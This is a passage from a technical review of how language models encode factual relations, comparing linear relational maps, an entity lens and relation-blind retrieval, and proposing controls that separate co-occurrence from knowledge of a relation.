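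An answer can therefore be easy to decode from a subject's hidden state even when that state isn't close to the answer's vector, and even when applying the same shift to every subject's state doesn't bring it close. This makes it more plausible that BERT's hidden states contained facts that Dufter and colleagues' cosine search missed, though BERT is a different kind of model.

The comparison is harsher than most retrieval tests because neither simple map had a list of candidates of the right type. Both also map from a middle layer to the last one, and the model may represent the same information differently in those two layers. W may partly be converting between these representations, which any relation would need.

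Xia and Kalita (2025), in *Linear Relational Decoding of Morphology in Language Models*, separated the contributions of the matrix W and the constant b in GPT-J. On 14 relations between word forms, such as plurals, W alone was 90% faithful, compared with 95% for W and b together. On the other relations, which include facts about the world, the figures were 40% and 61%. Adding a constant without the matrix could not reproduce the word forms.

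The constant mattered more for some other relations. For the colours of things in four languages, tested on Llama-7B, using the matrix alone scored 19%, adding only the constant scored 45%, and doing both scored 70%. This is possibly because the constant raises the scores of all colour words, which helps find the right type of answer, while the matrix brings out what is particular to the subject.

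### A subject vector as a combination of answers

Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026), in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, offer a theory of why linear maps should work at all. They consider N subjects and R relations, where relation r gives each subject s a single answer $g_r(s)$. Instead of storing the facts in the rest of the network, their construction writes all of a subject's answers into its own vector:

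$$x_s=(v_{g_1(s)},\,v_{g_2(s)},\,\dots,\,v_{g_R(s)},\,0)$$

Each v is a code made of +1s and −1s that identifies one possible answer. Austria's vector might contain the code for Vienna, then the code for German, then the code for the euro. The final 0 leaves room for the number j of the relation in the query. A small feed-forward network then keeps the block for relation j and erases the others:

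$$\text{output}=\sum_{\ell=1}^{R}\left(\left[v_{g_\ell(s)}-f_\ell(j)\right]_+-\left[-v_{g_\ell(s)}-f_\ell(j)\right]_+\right)$$

The brackets turn negative numbers into zero. The penalty $f_\ell(j)$ is 0 for the relation in the query and at least 2 for every other relation. Subtracting 2 or more from +1 or −1 gives a negative number, so every block except the requested one becomes zero.

For $N$ subjects and $R$ relations, the vectors need $6R\log_2 N+1$ numbers. With 4,096 subjects and 16 relations, that is 1,153, and doubling the number of subjects adds only 96.

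In this construction, the vector for an answer has its code in the first block and zeros elsewhere, so a cosine search would compare only the first blocks. It would return Austria's capital for every question about Austria, even though Austria's vector also contains the language and the currency. If the language were in the first block instead, the search would always return the language.

Training produced a similar arrangement in small networks. Ravfogel and colleagues trained one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. When the vectors were long enough, a separate linear map for each relation recovered nearly every answer from the vectors of held-out subjects. The vectors were combinations of the answers, though not in cleanly separated blocks. The researchers then rewrote the subject vectors to encode new facts and left the rest of the network unchanged. The network answered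 many of the questions about the new facts correctly, so it had learned a general way of selecting answers.

When the vectors were too short, the networks mostly confused relations. With 48 numbers per vector, accuracy was 59%, and 84% of the errors were correct answers about the same subject for a different relation, like giving Austria's language when the question asks for its capital. If the errors were random, only 0.37% would be of this kind.

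#### Probes on pretrained models

To look for the same structure in real models, Ravfogel and colleagues used five language models with 0.5 billion to about 14 billion parameters. For each relation, they trained a linear probe to map the subject's hidden state to the output vector of the answer's first token. They tested the probes on subjects left out of training, ranking the whole vocabulary. For facts about people, the mean reciprocal rank of the correct token was 0.44 at the input layer and 0.69 at the best layer. For films, it was 0.44 at the best layer.

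The language model Claude had compiled these facts, so the researchers repeated the test on T-REx, the largest source of facts in LAMA. The probes' Hits@1 was 0.53 to 0.55 across three models, compared with 0.14 to 0.18 for always giving the most common answer. Accuracy peaked about three quarters of the way through the layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, it ranged from 0.86 for languages spoken to 0.35 for birthplaces.

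These scores cover only facts for which the model already ranked the correct first token in its top three, so they don't measure how much the models know overall. The comparison with the most common answer also doesn't account for clues in names, which a probe can learn from the people in its training set. The rise in scores from the input layer to the best layer is better evidence that the model has added information about the subject, although part of that rise could come from combining the pieces of a name.

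Some templates for the first data set name the relation before the subject, as in "The century in which [subject] was born is ...", so the subject's hidden state can already contain information about the relation. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that their evidence from pretrained models is only correlational. They performed the intervention that supports their mechanism on the small networks.

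### Frequent pairs are easier to decode

If a subject's vector combines its answers, some may be much more prominent than others. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, linked prominence to how often the subject and object occur together in training text. They used GPT-J and two sizes of OLMo, a model family with public training data. For each relation, they counted how often its subjects and objects appeared in the same stretch of text, then measured how often an edit based on the linear map changed the model's answer as intended.

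The two measures correlated at r = 0.82. The correlation was weaker with the frequency of subjects alone (0.66) or objects alone (0.59). Linear maps became nearly perfect once a relation's subject-object pairs had occurred an average of about 1,000 times in OLMo-7B, 2,000 in GPT-J and 4,000 in OLMo-1B. In OLMo, it made little difference whether the model reached this count early or late in training.

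Static embeddings also learn from words that occur near each other, so pairs of words that often appear together should do well both in nearest-neighbour retrieval and under a linear map. These results therefore don't show whether a model that has learned such a pair knows the relation between the two words.

A model can answer correctly even when a subject and its object have a low co-occurrence count. Stars and their constellations occurred together only about 21 times on average, yet OLMo-7B gave the right constellation 84% of the time after five examples. Edits based on the linear map worked only 44% of the time. Merullo and colleagues leave open how the model recalls such facts.

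Rohweder and colleagues found a weaker link in the newer OLMo-3-7B. Faithfulness correlated at 0.46 with the number of documents containing both subject and object, and at 0.57 with the frequency of the object alone. They measured a different outcome, tested different relations and counted co-occurrences in whole documents instead of shorter stretches, so the two results are compatible.

### The entity lens

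Rohweder and colleagues wanted to predict how well a linear map would work for a relation without using the relation. They started by rearranging the map so that it separates what all subjects share from what is particular to one:

$$\beta Ws+b_\beta=\operatorname{mean}_i\left[F(s_i)\right]+\beta\,\operatorname{mean}_i\left[J_i(s-s_i)\right]$$

The constant $b_\beta$ here includes the correction β, unlike Hernandez and colleagues' version. The first term on the right is the same for every subject. The researchers dropped it and computed the Jacobians under the neutral prompt "{} is known for" instead of one that expresses the relation. This gives the *contrastive entity lens* for an entity e:

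$$\text{CEL}(e)=\operatorname{mean}_i\left[J_i(s_e-s_i)\right]$$

The $s_i$ are the states of eight reference entities of the same type, such as other countries. Subtracting them removes whatever e shares with the references. The *noncontrastive* version leaves out the subtraction:

$$\text{NEL}(e)=\operatorname{mean}_i\left[J_i s_e\right]$$

Either vector goes through the model's output layer, which ranks every token in the vocabulary. The researchers also asked the model the actual question, using a prompt with eight examples of the relation, and looked up its top answer $m_e$ in the lens's ranking. The score for relation r is

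$$A_r=-\operatorname{median}_e\ \log_{10}\operatorname{rank}(m_e)$$

A score of −1 means that the model's answer typically ranks tenth, and −3 that it ranks thousandth.

Across 28 relations on OLMo-3-7B, the contrastive score correlated with faithfulness at 0.7355. For capitals, the linear map agreed with the model 87.5% of the time, and the answer typically ranked about seventh under the lens. For people's fathers, the map agreed only 7.5% of the time, and the answer ranked about 5,100th. The lens had no information about either relation.

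The lens does not use the relation, but it differs from a cosine lookup because its Jacobians describe how the model's later layers would respond to the subject's state. An answer can therefore rank first without its vector being close to the subject's. The neutral prompt and the choice of reference entities also supply information that is unavailable to retrieval from a table of vectors.

Faithfulness and the lens score are both measured against the model's own answer, whether or not it is true. If a model gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, and the linear map and the lens both ranked Sydney first, this would count as a success on both measures. The correlation is therefore evidence about how a model arrives at its answers, not about how accurate they are.

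#### Controls and other models

The correlation does not seem to depend on how common the answers are in general. The model's average log probability for the answer tokens predicted neither faithfulness (−0.11) nor the lens score (0.10). Controlling for the average number of subjects that share an answer raised the correlation slightly, to 0.757, and controlling for both factors raised it to 0.784. Leaving out all the relations about one type of subject at a time, such as people, gave correlations between 0.696 and 0.799.

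Rohweder and colleagues repeated the test on six other models. The last column below uses the simplest map, which passes the subject's state straight to the output layer.

| Model | Contrastive lens | Noncontrastive lens | Direct decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.74 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| GPT-J 6B | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.47 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.47 |
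| Qwen3 8B Base | 0.66 | 0.62 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.34 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 0.50 | 0.51 | −0.20 |

The lens predicted faithfulness in every model, though less well in most than in OLMo. Direct decoding did better in Qwen3 8B and slightly better in GPT-J, but failed in Pythia. In some models, a simple readout can therefore predict which relations are linear, even though it is poor at producing the answers.

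With the original neutral prompt, the correlation for Qwen3 8B was only 0.34. Putting a line break before the name raised it to 0.66, because the name was no longer at the start of the input, where states were unusually large. Timkey and van Schijndel had found a similar distortion at the first position in GPT-2. Rohweder and colleagues tried the line break only after seeing the low result, so the higher figure is somewhat less reliable than the one for OLMo.

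The OLMo result also depends on a correction to two of the 28 relations. OLMo's tokenizer puts a separate space before a year, so on these two relations, both about presidents, the linear map first appeared perfect because it and the model both predicted a space. Moving the space into the prompt lowered faithfulness to 0.74 and 0.79. The correction is clearly right, but without it the correlation would have been 0.416.

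### Salience and the number of possible answers

Rohweder and colleagues explain their result by *salience*. An object is salient for a subject if the model readily produces it when the prompt doesn't ask for it. To measure this without the lens, they had the model continue "{} is best known for" and "Here are some facts about {}. First," and checked whether the correct object appeared in the continuation. A city's country appeared 96% of the time, a country's capital 29%, and a person's father 11%. Across 14 relations, this rate correlated at 0.57 with how often the lens put the correct object in its top five.

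A linear map can also succeed when there are few answers to choose from, so salience alone does not explain faithfulness. The table gives examples from OLMo-3-7B.

| Relation | Subjects per answer | Faithfulness | Typical rank of the model's answer under the lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| City to country | 1.3 | 89% | 3 |
| Country to capital | 1.0 | 87.5% | 7 |
| Landmark to continent | 189 | 92% | 270 |
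| Person to university | 1.3 | 59% | 24,000 |
| Country to currency | 1.3 | 40% | 31,000 |
| Person to father | 1.0 | 7.5% | 5,100 |

A landmark's continent is not very salient, but there are so few continents that the linear map can often agree with the model anyway. By contrast, almost every person has a different father, so the map has to find one name among hundreds, and it did so even less often than the lens score would predict. Relations with more subjects per answer tended to do better than the lens score predicted, with a correlation of 0.60. Popovič and Färber likewise found that the range of a relation's possible objects helps predict how well linear probes can identify the relation.

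The low score for fathers may also partly reflect missing knowledge, not only knowledge in a form that a linear map cannot decode. Faithfulness here includes questions that the model gets wrong, and some of its answers about obscure people's fathers may be guesses with no stable basis in the subject's state.

The contrastive lens can cancel the answer if the reference entities share it. Rohweder and colleagues tested this on the native language of 61 French speakers. "French" typically ranked 47th with eight non-French references but 665th with eight French ones, because the subtraction removed what all these people share. Without the subtraction, it ranked 55th with the same French references. The researchers therefore prefer the noncontrastive version, although neither version was clearly better across the seven models.

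### How much of the map depends on the relation

Rohweder and colleagues also separated the terms of the linear maps to see which one carries the relation. They chose 22 countries whose capital is not their largest city, so that no city could be the answer to both the capital and largest-city questions, and 24 athletes with a known sport and position. They combined the constant $b_\beta$ from one relation with different subject terms and counted the correct answers.

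| Constant combined with | Capital (22) | Largest city (22) | Position (24) | Sport (24) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Its own subject term | 12 | 12 | 19 | 22 |
| The other relation's subject term | 12 | 8 | 21 | 21 |
| The noncontrastive lens | 7 | 4 | 18 | 21 |
| The lens vector of a different type of subject | 0 | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 7 | 6 |

Swapping the subject terms did little harm, except on largest cities. For the other relations, the constant therefore carries most of the information about which question to answer, and the subject term is largely the same for every question. The lens could replace the subject term almost fully for athletes but only partly for countries.

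If the matrix were exactly the same for both relations, the score of a candidate c with output vector $u_c$ would split into two parts:

$$u_c\cdot(\beta Ws+b_r)=\underbrace{\beta\,u_c\cdot Ws}_{f(s,c)}+\underbrace{u_c\cdot b_r}_{g(r,c)}$$

This is the split suggested earlier as a way to test BERT. It would not be enough to tell birthplaces from places of death, but it can be enough to tell capitals from largest cities. Canberra and Sydney are both associated with Australia, and the constant for capitals only has to favour cities that are capitals of somewhere.

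Fathers and mothers would be a harder test than capitals and largest cities, because both answers are names of people. Rohweder and colleagues could not run this test because the linear maps for these relations almost never produced the correct name.

### From relations to individual facts

Despite the high correlation across relations, the lens is often a poor guide to which facts within a relation the linear map will recover. Rohweder and colleagues compared the two methods' ranks for individual facts and found a median within-relation correlation of only 0.235, with values ranging from −0.401 for universities to 0.664.

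Part of the problem is that both methods use only the first token of an answer. For 54 of the 91 people in the university relation, the model's first token was "University", which doesn't identify the university. A linear map that predicts "University" for everyone agrees with the model on all 54. Among the distinct answers, 61% of mothers and 58% of fathers also share their first token with someone else in the list. A map can therefore have high faithfulness on such a relation by predicting how answers usually begin, without extracting anything about the person.

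The state may also represent the wrong subject. For the actor Barry Sobel, the lens's top five tokens included "Jewish", "Israel" and "Holocaust", which fit the Brazilian rabbi Henry Sobel much better. For the star "rho01 Cnc", the top associations were "machining", "CNC" and "manufacturing", because the abbreviation for the constellation Cancer looks like "CNC", the abbreviation for computer-controlled machine tools. A readout may find no constellation there because the model did not recognise the star's name, even if the model could identify the constellation of a star with a familiar name.

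## Telling association from knowledge of a relation

Like the entity lens's results for whole relations, total scores for prompted queries and relation-blind retrieval give little information about individual facts. To find out whether the two methods succeed on the same facts, an experimenter has to run both with the same candidates and compare the results fact by fact.

### A worked example

Suppose that an experimenter does this for 1,000 facts and gets the following invented counts.

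| | Retrieval right | Retrieval wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt right | 300 | 150 | 450 |
| Prompt wrong | 120 | 430 | 550 |
| Total | 420 | 580 | 1,000 |

The prompt gets 45% of the facts right and retrieval gets 42%. Both are right on 30%, compared with the 0.45 × 0.42 = 18.9% expected if their successes were independent, so they tend to succeed on the same facts. Only the prompt is right on 150 facts, and only retrieval is right on 120. The difference in accuracy comes entirely from these 270 facts (27% of the total). Coin flips would produce a split at least this uneven about 8% of the time, so these counts are only weak evidence that the prompt is more accurate.

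Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, used a single number for this kind of comparison, which they called error consistency. It also counts the cases that both methods get wrong. For two methods with accuracies $p_1$ and $p_2$,

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}},\qquad c_{\text{exp}}=p_1p_2+(1-p_1)(1-p_2)$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of cases on which both are right or both are wrong. In the example, $c_{\text{obs}}$ is 0.73 and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.508, so κ is 0.45. Independent methods score 0 and identical patterns of success score 1. Geirhos and colleagues used the measure to compare people with image-recognition networks. The networks made more consistent errors with one another than people did, but in two of three experiments their consistency with people was close to zero.

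Pooling relations can inflate κ. Suppose that both methods score 80% on one relation and 10% on another, with 500 facts each, and that their successes are independent within each relation. Each method scores 45% overall, so by chance both would succeed on about 20% of the facts, but they both succeed on 32.5%. The excess arises only because both methods score higher on the same relation. κ should therefore be calculated separately for each relation.

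κ also has a low ceiling when one method is much more accurate than the other, as *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) points out. If a large model scored 95% and retrieval 40%, κ could not exceed 0.07, even if the model knew every fact that retrieval got right. For strong models, the four counts are more informative than κ.

Even a high κ would not show that prompting and retrieval share a mechanism. Geirhos and colleagues give the example of two sorting algorithms that produce identical output by different steps. Prompting and retrieval may also agree because both depend on the training text. In *Popular but Wrong* (2025), the number of times a question's entity and its answer occurred together was the best predictor of accuracy for films and songs, with partial correlations of up to 0.39. Accuracy was higher still when the answer appeared in a large share of the entity's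 mentions. Frequent co-occurrence also helps retrieval that ignores the relation.

### What each outcome supports

The rival explanations in this table include a *leading candidate set*, meaning a list of possible answers that largely determines which one is chosen. A list of national capitals is leading for Austria because Vienna is the only Austrian city on it.

| Outcome | What it supports | What else could explain it |
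|---|---|---|
| Both right | The two entities are associated, and the model can state the fact | The model answered from the association alone, or the candidate set was leading |
| Only the prompt right | The model has information that cosine similarity missed, possibly about the relation | A guess at a common answer, a clue in the name or wording, or distorted geometry that hid an association |
| Only retrieval right | The two entities are associated | Poor wording hid a fact that the model has learned, or retrieval was lucky because of a hub or a leading candidate set |
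| Both wrong | Very little | Poor wording and distorted geometry may each have hidden the fact |

Some of the disagreements between BERT and fastText that Dufter and colleagues list show how hard it is to interpret a single answer. BERT correctly named Microsoft as the developer of Internet Explorer, while fastText chose Google. But BERT also named Microsoft as the developer of PostScript, which Adobe created, so Microsoft may simply be its default answer. fastText correctly matched Steve Jobs with Apple, but this is equally doubtful evidence of knowledge because Apple may be a hub. fastText also gave Apple as the employer of Grady Booch, who worked for IBM, and as the origin of the football club Torino F.C.'s name.

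Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, offer a way to sort the correct answers a prompt gets. They treat a prediction as confident if it is among the model's top three for at least five paraphrases of the query. They then check whether the answer could have come from overlap with the subject's name, from a typical personal name, or from a prompt that favours one answer regardless of the subject. They use the subject's Wikipedia page views as a rough guide to whether the model has memorised the fact.

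They examined a set of 1,209 facts that GPT-2 XL predicts correctly and that researchers often use to study recall. They judged that 510 of the predictions probably relied on such shortcuts, and that 365 concerned subjects too obscure for the model to have memorised the fact. They judged obscurity by page views, which are only a proxy, so the model may have learned some of those 365 facts. These categories seem to reflect real differences inside the models. Middle feed-forward layers mattered most for exact recall, while guesses and shortcuts depended more on late layers at the last token.

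No published study seems to give the four counts for prompts and relation-blind retrieval. The closest is *Cognitive Dissonance* (Liu, Casper and colleagues, 2023), which compared prompted answers from GPT-2 XL and GPT-J with linear probes trained on their hidden states. On two of three question sets, the prompt was right and the probe wrong nearly as often as the reverse. In most disagreements, at least one of the two was uncertain. A weighted average of the two methods' probabilities, with weights tuned on separate examples, beat the probe alone in four of six tests. For GPT-J on science questions, prompting scored 84.1%, the probe 88.6% and the combination 90.5%. This suggests that the two methods drew on partly different information, but a trained probe is much more flexible than cosine similarity, and a better prompt might have changed the pattern.

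A disagreement rate of 27% also needs a baseline, because the same method can give different results when the prompt changes. *Do We Know What LLMs Don't Know?* (Zhao, Köksal and colleagues, 2025) tested six ways of deciding whether a model knows the answer to a multiple-choice question. Reordering the answer options changed the verdict on between 3% and 39% of questions, depending on the method and model. Different methods applied to the same model and prompts agreed on as few as 7% of questions, largely because some found gaps in knowledge far more often than others. If two wordings of a prompt gave different results for 25% of the facts, a 27% disagreement between prompting and retrieval would not suggest a different mechanism.

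### Training models on co-occurrence or on the fact

Comparing outcomes on existing models cannot show how the models learned each fact. Zhang, Li and Wu (2024), in *Co-occurrence is not Factual Association in Language Models*, controlled how models learned facts by teaching them invented ones from two kinds of text. Their data contained 20 pairs of linked facts, such as "the capital of Andoria is Copperton" and "Copperton is famous for its lion".

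The *narrative* text stated each fact directly, in ten different wordings. The *referencing* text conveyed it indirectly, through a temporary attribute. For a real country, such a passage might give London, Paris and Rome different colours, with green for Paris, and then state that the capital of France is green. All three cities occur with France equally often, so a model can't identify the capital from co-occurrence within the passage and has to connect the two statements about green.

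After training, the researchers calculated two ratios for a subject h, relation r and correct object t:

$$\text{comparison}=\frac{p(t\mid h,r)}{p(t'\mid h,r)}\qquad\qquad\text{negation}=\frac{p(t\mid h,r)}{p(t\mid h,\text{not }r)}$$

t′ is a random object of the same type, such as another city. The negation ratio compares the probability of "Paris" after "The capital city of France is" with its probability after "The capital city of France is not". A model that has learned only which words go together should have a high comparison ratio but a negation ratio near 1. The models trained on narrative text showed this pattern, while those trained on referencing text had high values for both ratios.

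The two groups also differed when they had to use the facts. The table gives accuracy after five examples.

| Task | Llama 3 8B, narrative | Llama 3 8B, referencing | Gemma 7B, narrative | Gemma 7B, referencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 100% | 100% | 100% | 95.0% |
| Multiple choice | 58.2% | 98.8% | 53.1% | 98.8% |
| Reversed question | 52.5% | 97.5% | 49.9% | 92.5% |
| Indirect reasoning | 65.0% | 84.0% | 55.0% | 68.0% |
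| Two linked facts | 38.8% | 92.5% | 36.2% | 81.2% |

A typical indirect question asked which of two cities' famous animals runs faster, so guessing would often be right about half the time. Gemma's score of 55.0% is barely better than that. The larger 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 answered every direct question correctly after narrative training, but it still scored only 35.0% on questions that needed two facts, compared with 91.2% after training on referencing text.

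The direct questions alone would have been a misleading test of knowledge, since everything scored at least 95%. They also couldn't show whether a model used the relation. Each invented country had one city and each city one animal, so a model could answer correctly by knowing which names went together and what type of answer was needed. Giving each country both a capital and a different largest city would have made the test stricter.

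"Co-occurrence" here also means more than the association that relation-blind retrieval measures. In narrative text, the word "capital" appears alongside the names of the country and the city, so a model can learn to associate all three. It could then distinguish a capital from a largest city and still ignore "not". A low negation ratio is therefore evidence of shallow learning, but it doesn't show that the model has learned only an association between two entities.

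#### Where the two kinds of learning sit

Zhang and colleagues reset layers to their values from before the training, a few at a time, to locate what the models had learned. After training on narrative text, accuracy on direct questions depended mainly on changes in the middle layers, but multiple-choice accuracy depended on changes in the lowest third. After training on referencing text, both depended on changes in the lowest third.

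They then used this finding to improve narrative training by training a model, resetting the upper two thirds of its layers, and training it again on the same text. Llama 3 8B's multiple-choice accuracy rose from 58.2% to 71.3%, and its accuracy on two linked facts rose from 38.8% to 51.2%. Training only the lowest third from the start did not help overall, giving 51.2% on multiple choice and 40.5% on linked facts. The researchers suspect that the lower layers learn co-occurrence when they are the only layers being trained, so the division between layers is a tendency in how these models learn rather than a fixed boundary.

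Training on referencing text also helped with real facts recently added to Wikipedia, though by less. Llama 3 8B scored about 98% on direct questions after training on either kind of text. On questions combining several facts, it scored 74.6% after training on referencing text and 61.3% after narrative text. The study covers only fine-tuning of pretrained models on two styles of text, so it does not show how models learn most of their facts.

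### Later findings that complicate the distinction

A model can fail a reasoning test even if it has learned more than co-occurrence. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, found that models failed to combine two facts even when they answered questions about single facts with 97% accuracy. Pretraining on text that combined facts helped with new questions about the people in that text, but never with questions about people who had appeared only in single facts. The low scores on linked facts after narrative training may therefore be partly due to a lack of training text that combines facts about those entities.

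Facts learned by rote can also become more usable later. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful* (2025), models memorised facts in one direction and could not at first reverse them. After training on the reverse direction for only some of the facts, they could reverse the others too, so what they had memorised was enough to support reversal.

A more serious difficulty is that wrong answers based on association can look like correct recall inside the model. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace. Obama is associated with Chicago, but he was not born there. People can make the same kind of mistake. The paper's matching example of a correct answer is that Obama studied in Chicago, but he actually taught there.

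Cheang and colleagues blocked attention from the subject to the end of the prompt and measured how much the model's predictions changed. They classed a wrong answer as an associated error if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of 12,293 answers from Llama 3 8B, 3,506 were correct, 1,406 were associated errors and 7,381 were unassociated errors. Associated errors made up 14% of answers about the most popular subjects and 1% of those about the least popular.

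They then trained detectors to distinguish correct answers from errors, scored by the probability that a detector ranks a random correct answer above a random error, where 0.5 is chance. The best detector, which used the last token's hidden state, scored 0.93 on unassociated errors but only 0.69 on associated ones. The probability the model assigned to its answer scored 0.86 on unassociated errors and 0.49 on associated ones. Some of the similarity between associated errors and correct answers follows from how the researchers defined the groups, but disrupting the subject's hidden states, which played no part in the definition, produced the same pattern. So neither confidence nor a probe reliably shows whether a correct answer came from the relation or from an association.

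Relying on an association is not always a fault. *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* points out that a model can only guess at facts missing from its training data. Guessing a birthplace from an Italian name counts against the model's knowledge only if the training text contained the answer.

Closeness is also an imperfect sign that two things appear together in the training text. *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why* (2025) trained networks on the individual links of artificial graphs and found that the embeddings also reflected connections several steps long, so two nodes could be close together without sharing a link. By analogy, a composer might be close to a country because the text connects the composer to a birthplace and the birthplace to the country, even if it rarely mentions the composer and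 the country together.

### Predicting what a model knows from another model's embeddings

Embeddings can also predict which facts a model will get right. Sharma, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Knowledge Probing of Large Language Models by Adapting Pre-trained Embeddings*, call their method PEEK. It works in three steps:

1. Ask a language model whether each of a sample of true statements is true or false, and record whether it answers correctly.
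2. Turn each statement into a vector using a separate embedding model.
3. Train a linear layer on the vectors to predict the language model's successes, and test it on new statements.

The statements came from two databases of facts, DBP-100k and YAGO310. The researchers report accuracy of up to about 90%, but this should be compared with the accuracy of always predicting the more common outcome. The table shows results for the most accurate of seven embedding models in each case, which makes the method look slightly better than it is.

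| Model tested | DBP-100k, common outcome | DBP-100k, PEEK | YAGO310, common outcome | YAGO310, PEEK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.2% | 81.7% | 68.0% | 71.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.7% | 91.1% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| GPT-4o | 69.5% | 88.7% | 51.2% | 60.3% |

PEEK works well on DBP-100k but only modestly on YAGO310. When GPT-4o reasoned before answering questions from DBP-100k, PEEK scored 91.6%, but always predicting the more common outcome scored 83.1%. Every embedding model failed for Llama 3.3 70B.

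The linear layer makes all of these predictions from another model's vectors, and its only information about the tested model is the record of right and wrong answers. It may learn that language models do well on famous places and badly on obscure athletes, or that they accept statements that sound plausible. Because each vector represents a whole statement, the layer may also learn which relations are easy. The embedding models and the language models were probably trained on much of the same text, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the embedding models may have been trained on text generated by GPT models.

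Llama 3.1 8B's hidden states predicted its successes on DBP-100k with 73.5% accuracy. A baseline that used another model's embeddings, with no access to Llama, reached 81.7%.

#### Similar amounts of knowledge about linked entities

Sahu, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Homophily in Large Language Models*, found a related pattern across five language models and five databases of triples. They asked each model whether each triple was true, and gave every entity v a score K(v), the share of its triples that the model accepted. They then compared each entity with the set N(v) of entities linked to it:

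$$H(v)=1-\frac{1}{|N(v)|}\sum_{u\in N(v)}\left|K(v)-K(u)\right|$$

H is 1 when a model knows as much about an entity as about each of its neighbours. Most values were around 0.8, and real neighbours were more alike in how much the model knew about them than the same number of randomly chosen entities. For instance, countries formed a well-known cluster, and the players and events of historical football formed a less well-known one.

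Part of this similarity is built into the measure. The triple that links two entities counts towards both their scores, so two entities with no other triples always have identical scores. The random comparison does not correct for this, because random pairs rarely share a triple.

Text embeddings may add little to such predictions. In the group's earlier paper, *A Graph Perspective to Probe Structural Patterns of Knowledge* (Sahu, Qi and colleagues, 2025), networks predicted entities' scores about as well from arbitrary identity codes as from text embeddings, while information about linked entities improved the predictions. This fits PEEK's results only loosely, because PEEK predicts single statements rather than averages over an entity's triples.

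If the facts in a fact-by-fact comparison concern clusters of linked entities, a model's successes will be clustered too, so 1,000 facts will amount to fewer than 1,000 independent observations. Calculations that assume independence, like the coin-flip figure of 8%, will then make differences look more certain than they are.

### Controls that separate the explanations

The most direct control is to change the relation and keep the subject. Take a person s who was born in city a and died in city b, and let S be a method's score for a candidate. The quantity

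$$D(s)=\left[S(s,\text{birth},a)-S(s,\text{birth},b)\right]-\left[S(s,\text{death},a)-S(s,\text{death},b)\right]$$

measures how much more the method favours the birthplace when the question is about birth. For relation-blind retrieval it is always zero. For the kind of model considered earlier, which only adds an association to a general preference for certain answers, it cancels out over pairs of people whose cities are reversed. A clearly positive average over such pairs therefore means that the model has information about which city goes with which relation for each person.

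Published studies have used parts of this control. For their negation ratio, Zhang and colleagues kept the subject and object but reversed the relation. Rohweder and colleagues swapped the terms for capitals and largest cities within linear maps. Ravfogel and colleagues counted how many of the errors in small networks were correct answers to a different question about the same subject. No published study seems to have used pairs of people who were each born where the other died.

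A second safeguard is to use one candidate set for several relations. If birthplace, place of death and workplace all share one list of cities, the list can't indicate which relation the question is about, and retrieval can score at most 1/m wherever the answers differ. Dufter and colleagues drew a separate list for each relation. Meng and colleagues ranked one large set of entities for all 19 relations in their medical tests, but without a relation-blind score for comparison.

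Wrong answers should also include close associates of the subject. For Australia's capital, Sydney and Melbourne are much harder alternatives to Canberra than Lima and Oslo. If the wrong answers include each subject's nearest candidates from a large list, retrieval from the short list of options gives the same top answer as a search of the whole list. The experimenter can choose the associates with several sets of embeddings to avoid tailoring the test to one model's errors. No published test of facts about entities seems to choose its wrong answers this way. Gekhman and colleagues came close by using wrong answers generated by the model itself, many of which are likely to be associates, but Zhang and colleagues used random objects of the right type in their comparison ratio.

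Running retrieval with another model's embeddings shows how much of a score could come from patterns in text that many models share. If fastText finds the same answers as BERT's own vectors, those answers are poor evidence of anything particular to BERT. Dufter and colleagues used this control for prompted queries, and Barenholtz used it for geographical information in hidden states. PEEK shows why predictions of what a model knows need this control.

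Finally, researchers should report the margin between prompt and retrieval for each relation, as Linzen did for analogies. The overall margin of three points in the worked example could come from one relation on which the prompt leads by 60% to 30% and another, equally large, on which retrieval leads by 54% to 30%. Dufter and colleagues' main comparison averages over relations, which hides such differences. Ushio and colleagues scored a fastText baseline on each relation, but they measured how well models rank pairs rather than accuracy. No published study seems to report these margins for LAMA's relations with the same candidates for both methods.
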